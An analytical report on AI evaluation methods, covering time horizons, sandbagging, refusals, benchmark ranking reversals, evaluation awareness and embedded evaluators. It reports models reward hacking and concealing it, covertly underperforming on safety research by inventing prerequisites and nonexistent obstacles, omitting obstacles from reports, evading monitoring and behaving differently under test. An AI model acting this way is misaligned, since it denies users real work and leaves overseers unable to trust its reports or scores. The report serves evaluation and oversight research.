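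METR has very few tasks long enough to narrow these estimates down. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks in the suite are meant to take a person 16 hours or more. When METR discarded the cheating runs, it had no data left for several informative long tasks, which helps explain why the upper limit is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. The intervals also don't include the uncertainty from the choice of rule. A reader who saw only the first row would think Sol could manage about 40 hours at most, but the estimate in the last row is almost seven times that.

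The scoring rule mattered less for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.4. According to Smith's secondary report on METR's preliminary results, the model's time horizon was about 5.7 hours when reward hacking counted as failure and about 13 hours when it counted as success. That is a factor of 2.3, compared with roughly 24 or more for Sol.

METR nevertheless believed that Sol fell short of the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for handling dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had given METR access to Sol, a guide to setting up the Codex harness, updated answers to a questionnaire from METR's earlier risk report, and Sol's scores on other benchmarks. From these scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, METR concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research weren't significantly beyond the state of the art. It therefore didn't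 expect Sol to make fully automated AI research possible.

This judgement can be sound even though the time horizon estimate is unreliable, because METR only needed to establish that Sol was below a very high threshold. But it depends on scores that OpenAI supplied and on the assumption that Sol followed the trend. METR's own measurement could hardly have shown otherwise, since its plausible values ranged from 5 to more than 270 hours.

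METR also found some reassurance in Sol's misconduct. Sol's cheating and concealment were fairly overt, and OpenAI detected incidents in internal use and reported them to METR. This suggests that OpenAI would also have noticed more dangerous tendencies. METR says it could become more worried if later models show much less misconduct, because they may have learned to avoid detection. It says that distinguishing better behaviour from better concealment requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a traditional test before release doesn't provide.

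### Models that hold back

Elicitation can also fail because the model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that, in its 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic considers it possible that models could sandbag tests of dangerous capability, either because people instruct them to or by their own choice. A model might do so, for example, to improve its chances of release or to reduce the monitoring it faces.

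OpenAI has measured covert underperformance in GPT-6 Astra, though not on a test of dangerous capability. Its researchers noticed that Astra, when working on safety research, added unnecessary prerequisites, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. They then gave it matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as capabilities work. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, reports that Astra met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria when the tasks were described as safety research and about 16% when they were described as capabilities work. Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by 50%, to about 9 percentage points if the starting gap was 6.

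In most of the sessions where researchers had noticed Astra underperforming, its reasoning contained no obvious decision to do so, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag misalignment. Marcus Williams said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thinks a simpler explanation is that Astra underperforms on tasks it treats as dubious instead of openly refusing them.

If he is right, the problem could easily extend to capability tests, because an evaluator testing whether a model can build a weapon or attack a network has to give it suspicious-looking tasks. The model's motive for underperforming would matter a great deal in deciding whether to trust it, but the score would be too low whatever the motive. A larger token budget wouldn't necessarily correct the score. OpenAI's comparison suggests a better check, which is to give the model the same work under a harmless description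 and see whether its score rises.

### Refusals and fallback models

When a model refuses openly, the evaluator at least knows that the task didn't measure its ability. Testing a version without safeguards then shows what the model could do if its safeguards failed, and testing the released version shows what the public can get from it today. Training a model not to refuse may change other behaviour, so evaluators shouldn't assume that the two versions otherwise behave alike.

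Some products hand a blocked request to another model, as Anthropic's do with Fable 5. Artificial Analysis labels some of its Claude results "with fallback", which means the second model's answers to these requests count towards the score. The score therefore measures two models combined, though it is listed under one model's name.

Suppose a filter blocks a model from answering 10 of 100 general questions and 60 of 100 biology questions. The model solves 66 of the 90 general questions it answers and 30 of the 40 biology questions. The fallback solves 5 of the 10 blocked general questions and 25 of the 60 blocked biology questions. Without the filter, the model would have solved 8 of those 10 general questions and 45 of those 60 biology questions.

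| How the evaluator treats blocked questions | General test | Biology test |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 66% | 30% |
| Leave out | 73% | 75% |
| Use the fallback's answers | 71% | 55% |
| Remove the filter | 74% | 75% |

The treatment of blocked questions changes the model's score by at most 8 points on the general test, but on the biology test its score ranges from 30% to 75%. The 55% figure is the most useful for customers because it reflects the performance they get. Someone assessing what an attacker could do after getting past the filter needs the 75% figure, and either lower figure would badly mislead them. Leaving out the blocked questions happens to give the right answer here, but it would not if the filter blocked mainly the hardest ones.

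Developers can also change a model's safeguards without changing its name. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as saying it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after seeing their resistance to jailbreaks worsen. Results from before such an adjustment no longer describe the safeguards customers face. One user quoted there said GPT-6.2 Astra flatly refused his mathematical work at first but became useful after an update. A single account can't establish what OpenAI changed, but evaluators should record when they measured refusals, especially in the week of a launch.

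### Rankings on alignment benchmarks

Developers and researchers also use fixed sets of questions to measure how models behave, and the scores depend on the set-up much as other benchmark scores do. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) tested whether an evaluator could change which of two models looked better just by choosing among ordinary set-ups.

The researchers tested three small open models, Qwen 2.5, Mistral and Yi 1.5, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used five benchmarks: TruthfulQA, which tests truthfulness; BBQ and CrowS-Pairs, which test for social bias; ToxiGen, which covers implied hate speech; and XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests. They varied the prompt, the number of worked examples in it and the randomness of the answers. They also took each answer either from the text the model wrote or from the probability it gave each option.

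For each pair of models, they calculated how often the set-up reversed the usual winner:

reversal share = min(N_A, N_B)/N

N is the number of set-ups, N_A is the number in which model A scored higher, and N_B is the number in which model B did. The share is zero if one model never scores lower than the other, and it can't exceed 50%. The table gives the share for the least stable pair of models on each benchmark.

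| Benchmark | Set-ups | Largest reversal share | Different orders of the three models (out of six) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 47.9% | 5 |
| BBQ | 48 | 43.8% | 4 |
| ToxiGen | 48 | 35.4% | 5 |
| XSTest | 48 | 29.2% | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 12 | 25.0% | 3 |

On TruthfulQA, one model in the least stable pair won 23 of the 48 set-ups and the other won at most 25. An evaluator who wanted either model to win could have found many ordinary-looking set-ups in which it did. On XSTest, all six possible rankings of the three models occurred, although one appeared only when the researchers included the setting that made answers most random.

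Holding the scoring method constant made model rankings more stable on some benchmarks. When Li and colleagues used only the probabilities that the three models assigned to the answer options, the models kept the same order on TruthfulQA in all 12 set-ups. With written answers, the largest reversal share was 36%. But on ToxiGen the probabilities gave a less stable ranking than the written answers, so neither method is generally more reliable.

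The reversal share can exaggerate the importance of reversals between models with close scores, because it counts a lead of one question the same as a lead of 50. With about 295 questions, the standard error of each score is up to 2.9 points, so some of the reversals are probably between models that this test was too small to separate. Those reversals would still mislead a reader who saw a ranking without error bars.

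In a separate case study, Li and colleagues ran only the Qwen model through three widely used evaluation packages, with nominally the same settings. Its scores differed by 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 points on BBQ. Each package drew its own 300 questions, but the standard error of a difference between two such samples is only about 4 points, so sampling error can't explain the spread. The packages score different things under the same benchmark name. For example, one compares the probabilities of the full answers, while another compares the probabilities of the letters A to D. Li and colleagues say they can't tell how much each difference between the packages contributed.

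They also state the limits of the main experiment. They compressed the models to run on consumer hardware, used one fixed selection of questions per benchmark and chose the set-ups by hand. They didn't test large or closed models, jailbreaks or agents, and they call the benchmarks "alignment-related" because they don't claim to have measured safety in general. Their final figures come from a complete rerun after they found eight problems in their code, the most important of which had cut prompts short. The study is good evidence that an evaluator can choose the winner among small models of similar quality, but its percentages don't show how often the rankings of frontier models would reverse.

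### Conduct in a test and in real use

Even if evaluators agreed on one set-up, they would still have to find out whether a model behaves the same way outside it. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, by OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026), compares an agent's decisions in a test with similar decisions in production, meaning real use. In the test, an agent working on a long task meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide how to respond. Infobae, which reports the study's figures, says that the production cases came from anonymised records of Codex.

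All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. This is the opposite of the usual fear that models behave well only during tests. The models' reasoning described the situation as an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

But noticing the test doesn't seem to have caused the difference by itself. When Hsu and Arnesen told the agent only that it was being evaluated, its success rate didn't change significantly. The rate rose substantially when they also told it what the test was measuring, and fell substantially when they named a wrong objective.

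The wrong objective was resisting prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions for a model in a file or web page. For example, an agent tidying a software project might open a file containing the line "Do not delete this folder because the payments team still uses it." If the agent treats this as a real warning, it leaves the folder alone. If it treats the line as the evaluator's test of whether a stray instruction can distract it from the user's request, it deletes the folder as the correct response.

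Infobae reports that the agent succeeded in 46.1% of attempts overall. It succeeded in 61.3% of those in which it correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, and in 22.8% of those in which it thought the test was about injection. These figures can't prove that the guess caused the behaviour, because a model that guesses well may also behave well for other reasons. The experiment in which the researchers supplied the objective is better evidence. Wrong guesses probably don't explain the whole gap. If the success rate had been 61.3% across all attempts, the overall rate would have risen by about 15 points, less than half of the largest gap.

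Some of the remainder may come from imperfect matching, which Hsu and Arnesen acknowledge. A difference between test and real use can be split into two parts:

test score − real score = effect of different cases + effect of the test on behaviour

Suppose 80% of warnings in real use are plain and 20% are ambiguous, and a model respects 90% of the plain ones and 50% of the ambiguous ones. Its score in real use is 82%. If only 30% of the warnings in the test are plain, the same behaviour gives a score of 62%. If the model also misreads the test, and its rate for each kind of warning falls by 10 points, the score drops to 52%. Of the 30-point gap between test and real use, 20 points come from the mix of warnings and 10 from the change in the model's behaviour.

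Hsu and Arnesen tried to reduce the effect of differences between cases by choosing real decisions that tested a comparable distinction. Such matching is always approximate, and test writers have a reason to favour difficult cases. OpenAI lists this kind of selection as a general weakness of traditional safety tests, along with models recognising that they are being tested. The study therefore supports the claim about objectives more strongly than any particular estimate of the gap.

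The gaps also affect comparisons between models. They differ by up to 27 points, so two models that respect warnings equally often in real use could score very differently on the test. The gaps were largest for the models that most often voiced a wrong objective, so the test partly ranked models by how well they guessed its purpose. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published a month later, still includes fixed tests among the company's three approaches. According to Infobae, OpenAI uses them to compare models and catch regressions, but warns that newer models notice inconsistent tool replies and artificial data more easily. Newer models may therefore recognize tests that seemed realistic to earlier ones.

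Outsiders also can't repeat the study. OpenAI says in a separate post that outside evaluators generally can't see private conversations, which often leaves the most informative evidence with the company that built the model. OpenAI would benefit from a finding that its models behave better in real use than in tests. An independent check of the matching would make the result much more convincing, though OpenAI's interest is no reason to dismiss it.

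### When awareness improves the score

People usually worry that a model will behave better when told it is being tested, and a small experiment with Claude Fable 5.2 found this effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

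This result may not contradict Hsu and Arnesen's finding that telling a model about the test made no significant difference, because peralice's line also stated what the test was measuring. So did the intervention that changed behaviour in OpenAI's study. Running Fable with the line reduced to "This is a test" would show whether stating the objective mattered here too. The experiments also used different models and tasks, and peralice calls the results very tentative after a couple of days' work.

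Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on peralice's whole benchmark, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But Fable also exploited weak scoring in a Terminal-Bench task whose flaws weren't a deliberate trap. From this and other checks, peralice concluded that Fable lies, overclaims and exploits weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5. If that is right, much of the 20-point difference came from Fable recognising traps rather than from greater honesty.

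Anthropic publishes figures on evaluation awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses those for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for examining the model's internals reviewed each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scored how far awareness of the test had shaped the model's choices. The judge connected that awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

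cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't estimate whether this made Mythos behave better or worse, or by how much. The omission makes the 43% hard to use. Suppose an audit finds serious misconduct in 2% of transcripts. If the model never misbehaved in the 43% where awareness shaped its choices, it must have misbehaved in 3.5% of the others, and that could be the better estimate for real use. If awareness caused contrived misbehaviour instead, the real rate could be below 2%. Publishing the rate of misconduct separately for the two groups would at least show which direction is more likely.

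Outside evaluators face the same difficulty with less information. Ivanov noted in a forum post that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and related behaviour, cited evaluation awareness as a reason it couldn't properly assess the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Kumari, Anthropic accepts in its risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. OpenAI uses a broader term, "metagaming", for reasoning about oversight or feedback from outside the task. Researchers can use this term without deciding what a model believes, which is useful because a model may switch between beliefs about its situation.

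Tests can also miss misconduct because they are too short or cover the wrong situations. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for very long tasks that the company had begun to use internally. The model failed in new ways that existing tests hadn't caught, and OpenAI paused access, then built new tests from these incidents. OpenAI says that improving the model on these tests led to safer behaviour in production, which suggests that a conduct test can predict real behaviour if its tasks resemble real use, including in length.

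Outsiders have some records of real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 coding sessions from a public collection and from the research group Transluce's own work. About 2% contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring. Because these were real sessions, the agents had little reason to think they were being tested. But people who publish their sessions and AI researchers may use agents differently from most customers, so these rates may not generalize.

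### GPT-6.2 Astra's alignment score

GPT-6.2 Astra set a record on one measure of conduct while critics complained about how it behaved. SemiAnalysis gave Astra an alignment score of 37.6% on its GDPx tasks, compared with the previous best of 9.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. In a post reprinted by thezvi, SemiAnalysis attributes much of the gain to healthcare and insurance tasks, in which Astra asked for permission before acting and didn't leak personal data.

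Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 28 points. Even if only 40 of the 206 tasks had counted towards the score, the gap would be about three standard errors. The result is good evidence that Astra more often did what SemiAnalysis wanted on these tasks, in this set-up. It is weaker evidence about conduct on other kinds of work, since asking for permission and protecting personal data are only part of good conduct. Astra may also have recognised what some tasks were testing. According to OpenAI's system card, quoted by thezvi, it showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. A comparison with real healthcare or insurance work would show whether it is equally careful there.

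thezvi's own view is that Astra "seems pretty misaligned". He warns of reward hacking, sandbagging and a tendency to go beyond what the user asked for, and thinks Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will like. If he is right about graders, an AI-graded conduct test could overrate Astra, and people should check some of the results by hand.

Much of the criticism he collected is about the quality of Astra's work, which doesn't show whether the model is deceptive or disobedient. Testers at Every, for example, disliked its writing and found its designs repetitive. Other users praised its mathematics and code reviews. All these impressions have the advantage of coming from real work, but the users chose to comment, did different tasks and applied no common standard, so their reports can show that a problem occurs but not how often.

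The critics have some firmer evidence in the system card. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. This is compatible with the high GDPx score, because a model can protect a patient's data and still fail to mention that part of its analysis didn't run. GDPx is more useful to an insurer deciding whether to let Astra handle claims, but the omitted obstacles matter more to a laboratory planning to have it run a long experiment unsupervised.

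## What evaluators can do

Evaluators have to decide what a test is for before they run it, because an insurer and a laboratory that want to use the same model may need different tests. The steps below roughly follow the order of *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance for third-party evaluators from NAAIMES, an international network whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

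| Step | Fault it corrects |
|---|---|
| State the claim before testing | People use a score to support something the test didn't measure |
| Choose a set-up that fits the claim | The harness hides an ability or favours one model |
| Raise the token budget until scores level off, or call the result a lower bound | Running out of tokens looks like inability |
| Use several harnesses and repeat the runs | Luck, or a good fit with one harness, looks like skill |
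| Read transcripts and give the score under each counting rule | Cheating, refusals and broken tasks disappear into one number |
| Publish versions, settings, costs and logs | Nobody can explain or check the score |

### A test of an invented model

Suppose a government institute wants to know whether Heron, an invented model, would help a small criminal group break into company networks. Before testing, the institute writes down the claim that Heron can complete at least half of a set of simulated break-ins for less than $100 per success. It also notes what the test leaves out, such as tricking employees into revealing passwords. If the institute wrote the claim afterwards, it could word it to fit the results.

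Because the claim is about what Heron can do, the institute uses the best tools such a group could easily get. It runs Heron in a good general harness and in the developer's own coding product, both with compaction, and adjusts the prompts on 20 practice tasks that don't count toward the score. NAAIMES asks evaluators to record each adjustment, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Prompts and settings may differ between the two harnesses, since the aim is to get Heron's best performance in each, but the marking has to be the same or the scores won't be comparable.

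The tasks are new and private, as OpenAI recommends where possible. OpenAI also suggests checking whether a model can reproduce details of a task before starting it. If Heron can name a hidden file at that point, it was probably exposed to the task or something very close to it.

The institute then runs Heron three times on each of 106 tasks in each harness, with a limit of 50 million tokens per run. Between 25 million and 50 million tokens, Heron's success rate in the general harness rises from 43% to 48% and has not levelled off, so 48% is a lower bound. In the developer's product, it rises only from 54% to 56% and has nearly levelled off. The institute checks that no turn limit or timeout caused the levelling-off, because McFadyen and colleagues warn that either can produce a false plateau. It also keeps the results for small budgets, since they show what an attacker with little money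 could do.

Running each task three times reduces the luck in single runs, but it isn't as good as having three times as many tasks. The institute therefore calculates the standard error from the average result on each task:

SE = s/√T

T is the number of tasks and s is the standard deviation of the task averages. With 100 usable tasks and a standard deviation of 43 points, the standard error is 4.3 points. Treating the 300 runs as independent would give only 2.9 points.

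#### Reading the transcripts

Nobody can read 636 transcripts of up to 50 million tokens each, so the institute uses an AI system to flag suspicious runs, which is risky. The METR and Redwood researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had to leave much of their analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they described the agents' judgment and reliability as significantly worse than human researchers'.

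People at the institute therefore check every flagged run and a random 60 of the 312 successes that the AI system didn't flag. They find no cheating in those 60. When a random check of n cases finds nothing, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Here that is 5%, so the AI system could still have missed cheating in up to about 15 of the 312.

Transcripts can also weaken a result that looks reassuring. OpenAI describes a test in which Apollo Research indicated to GPT-5.5 that high scores might block its release or lead its developer to remove some of its abilities. The model still answered almost every question correctly, so there was little sign of sandbagging. But its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised an alignment test in 52% of those samples and in none of the comparison samples. The high scores are therefore weaker evidence of how the model would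 behave if it didn't suspect a test.

In Heron's case, the reviewers find that six of the 106 tasks are impossible because a server in the simulation never starts. They remove those tasks and sort the remaining runs by how they ended.

#### The resulting report

The institute's report begins with the set-up.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Heron can complete at least half of these simulated break-ins for less than $100 per success |
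| Model | Heron 1.0, release of 3 November 2026, max reasoning effort, public version with safeguards on |
| Tasks | 106 private tasks written for this test, six of them removed as impossible |
| Harnesses | General harness 2.3 and the developer's product 5.1, both with compaction; prompts and practice changes attached |
| Runs | Three per task in each harness, 50 million tokens per run, no turn limit |
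| Total computing cost | About $15,000 |

The results follow, with each harness in its own column.

| Result | General harness | Developer's product |
|---|---|---|
| Success within 1 million tokens | 15% | 22% |
| Success within 10 million tokens | 36% | 48% |
| Success within 25 million tokens | 43% | 54% |
| Success within 50 million tokens (headline) | 48% | 56% |
| Standard error of the headline | 4.3 points | 4.3 points |
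| Runs in which Heron cheated | 5% | 8% |
| Runs in which Heron refused | 7% | 6% |
| Runs that hit the token limit | 11% | 5% |
| Score if cheating counts as success | 53% | 64% |
| Score without the cheating runs | 51% | 61% |
| Score without the refusals | 52% | 60% |
| Score if impossible tasks count as failures | 45% | 53% |
| Average cost per success | $56 | $36 |

The institute concludes that Heron can probably complete half of the tasks, at well under $100 per success. It says "probably" because Heron succeeded in 56% of runs in the developer's product, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 64%. In another 19% of runs there, Heron cheated, refused or ran out of tokens. If it could have succeeded honestly in all of them, its score would be 75%. Heron failed the remaining 25% with tokens left, although it might succeed in some of those runs too with a better harness.

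Testing a version of Heron without safeguards would remove most of the uncertainty about refusals. If the developer won't supply one, evaluators should say so in their report.

The institute publishes its settings, costs and counts but not the full logs, which contain working attacks and the private tasks. It could release complete logs for ten harmless tasks it plans to retire and let a second evaluator inspect the rest in confidence. For its own benchmarks, Epoch AI publishes code very close to what it ran and plans to name the exact version behind each result, which would let others find even small changes.

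The $15,000 computing cost excludes the salaries of the people who wrote the tasks and checked the runs. An evaluator who wants to rank models on many kinds of work can save money by spreading the same number of tasks over more benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues project that careful allocation could cut the cost of a reliable ranking by up to 83%. Their argument for spreading tasks out assumes a new benchmark costs nothing to set up, which is rarely true for a small organisation. NAAIMES leaves open whether cheaper, reduced versions of a test count as good practice.

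### What readers can infer from missing scores

Few published results come with a report like Heron's, but readers can still work out how much a partial set of scores could be hiding. Suppose a developer ran 20 equally weighted benchmarks, each scored from 0 to 100, and published nine with a mean of 80. If k of n results are public and their mean is m, the overall mean lies between

km/n and km/n + 100(n − k)/n

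Here the lower limit is 9 × 80/20 = 36, which assumes every hidden score is zero. The upper limit is 36 + 55 = 91, which assumes every hidden score is 100. The width of the range depends only on how many results are missing, so it would be 55 points whether the nine disclosed scores were high or low.

Readers can narrow the range by making an assumption about how the developer chose which scores to publish. If the hidden scores average no more than the published ones, the overall mean lies between 36 and 80. If the developer published its nine highest scores and the lowest of those was 70, no hidden score can exceed 70, and the upper limit drops to 74.5.

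Both assumptions can fail, because a developer may care more about beating its rivals than about getting high scores. It might publish a 60 on a benchmark where the best rival got 50 and leave out a 95 on one where a rival got 97, so the hidden scores could be higher than the published ones.

Running some of the missing benchmarks is better than assuming their scores. If an outsider runs five of the 11 and gets a mean of 60, the range shrinks to 51–81. To combine these scores with the developer's, the outsider would have to use the developer's set-up, or at least know how it differed from their own.

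Asking how high the hidden scores would have to be is often more useful. If a rival has published all 20 of its results, with a mean of 70, the first model needs a total of 1,400 points to match it. Its nine published scores, with a mean of 80, provide 720, so the 11 hidden scores would have to average about 62. The headline comparison of 80 with 70 doesn't show that the ranking depends on whether they reach that average. A buyer may have some idea how likely that is from the model's predecessor or from similar tests.

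These calculations require the number of benchmarks the developer ran, but a table of nine scores looks the same whether the developer ran nine or 90. A developer with good reasons for withholding a score could still publish the full list of benchmarks it ran, with the reason beside each missing score.

### Reporting standards and shared software

OpenAI's playbook has one of the most complete lists of disclosures. Besides the model, tools and harness, OpenAI asks evaluators to report the number of turns and retries, the time taken, how they looked for cheating and refusals, and how confirmed cases changed the score. It makes all this subject to "any security or confidentiality concerns", which a reluctant company could cite to withhold much of the information.

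NAAIMES covers fewer kinds of test. Its guidance is for automated tests of models, mostly multiple-choice and open-ended questions. It excludes tests of agents, safeguards and conduct, although it says much of its advice also applies to agents. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results. For tests like Heron's, evaluators therefore also need other documents, including NIST's draft guidance.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to NAAIMES (safety and security chapter, Appendix 3). In Heron's test, internal validity means that a success reflects hacking skill rather than a fault in the scoring. External validity means that results on the simulated networks are evidence about real ones, and reproducibility means that another team could repeat the test and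 get a similar result. An evaluator would struggle to demonstrate any of these without records of the harness, budget and scoring rule. But a developer can give these records to a regulator without publishing them, and detailed records of some tests don't show whether the developer ran another with an unfavourable result.

Shared software makes it easier to keep good records. Inspect, the framework METR moved to, comes with many public benchmarks, and Epoch AI uses Inspect's log viewer to show token counts and how the software scored each answer. An outsider who has the log and the code can look for the cause of a strange score.

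Two evaluators who use the same software framework can still run different tests, because they may choose different prompts, tools and token limits. Sharing the framework helps most when they also share the task code and the settings file.

*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that AI companies give their private tests to third-party organisations, which would run them on many companies' models and publish the results but not the questions. For example, OpenAI could hand over the private part of GDPval. Outsiders would then no longer have to guess why a new model's score was missing from its launch table. The paper also proposes that companies agree on common methods for open benchmarks until such organisations exist. This would be cheaper, but each company could still choose which benchmarks to report.

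### Access before release and inside the company

Government access to unreleased models is fairly new. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* describes the first American agreements, from August 2024, which gave the institute now called CAISI access to major new models before and after release. Early access lets evaluators run missing tests before the launch publicity, but it doesn't show them the results the developer already has.

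An embedded evaluator works inside the company with roughly the access of an employee, so could see those results. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei promised to bring in such evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would do the same. Both companies have since signed agreements, but the terms differ substantially.

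| Developer | Evaluator | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risk assessments by six staff with employee-like access | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Review of the chemical and biological part of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Four months studying whether models could secretly work against their developer | Can speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved |
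| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | One training run |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Six weeks reviewing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Can't publish results about internal-only models |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Studying models' internals during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic acted first, announcing a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on 18 September. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had begun to receive employee-like access.

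Under this agreement, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can demand narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing what Anthropic removed, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. These terms followed hard bargaining. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

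OpenAI announced its agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi praises the choice of evaluators but considers their access nothing like an employee's. None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

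OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. OpenAI also gives evaluators things outsiders almost never get, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI links the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it had agreed to independent assessment of its safety controls. The programme may well satisfy the accord but still fall short of what Altman promised.

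The rules for publication matter as much as access. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Under these rules, readers will learn that something is missing, which they can't tell from most launch tables.

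#### What redaction does to a finding

METR's study of the speed of Anthropic's research, published on 5 November, shows how much redaction can limit an outside assessment. METR worked with internal data for about 11 weeks, interviewed staff and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow the acceleration.

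METR warned that the redactions included some of the findings behind its conclusions about risk. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up their AI research too. That is a serious reason, because a guide to faster AI research could increase the risk METR was studying. But the redactions leave readers to trust METR's judgement on evidence they can't examine, much as they have to trust a developer that publishes a score without its set-up. This study began before the embedded programme and was separate from it, so METR's new rights to contest redactions may lead to a fuller report next time.

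Trust in an evaluator depends on its independence. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that AI companies give it access and tokens, which it also uses for its own research and engineering. An evaluator that had to buy those tokens might have less money but be harder to pressure. Goodfire's position is more awkward because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and the agreement describes work that thezvi likens to contracting. In every case, the developer picks the evaluator and can decline to invite it back.

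OpenAI's four assessments concern alignment and safeguards, so none of them covers the benchmark tables in its announcements. An embedded evaluator could help check those tables with very little extra disclosure, for example by confirming that a company ran 20 benchmarks, published nine and had an overall mean of 66. Readers would then know the overall mean instead of a range of 36 to 91, and the company would not have to reveal any individual unpublished score.

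### Log-perplexity as a common yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers publish a measurement that requires much less of a set-up. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports the log-perplexity of the company's models since GPT-3.5. To measure it, a tester gives a model some text that was kept out of its training data. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Log-perplexity is the average of

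−ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

Lower values mean better predictions. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, meaning it gave the right token a geometric average probability of e^−0.99, or 37%. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, or 40%. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics after an upgrade to a model that scored about 0.76, or 47%.

The model only has to predict, so the tester needs no agent harness, tools or reasoning setting. The model can't refuse, run out of tokens halfway through a repair or exploit a badly written scoring program. The measure also stays useful when models solve every task in a set, which is why Pachocki expects it to outlast ordinary benchmarks.

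The choice of text becomes a problem in place of many of these difficulties. OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, as Free Press Journal points out, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement. A model trained on a lot of similar code would also do better than an equally good model trained mainly on novels. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI admits that the amount of held-out text is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the trend gets its shape from the way it is measured.

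Different tokenisers also make the figures hard to compare. For example, model A might split a 1,000-byte file into 250 tokens and have a log-perplexity of 0.80, while model B splits it into 325 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 0.65. A predicted the file better despite its higher log-perplexity, because its total prediction error is 250 × 0.80 = 200, while B's is 325 × 0.65 = 211. Dividing each total by the number of bytes, and by ln 2 to convert it to bits, gives 0.29 bits per byte for A and 0.30 for B.

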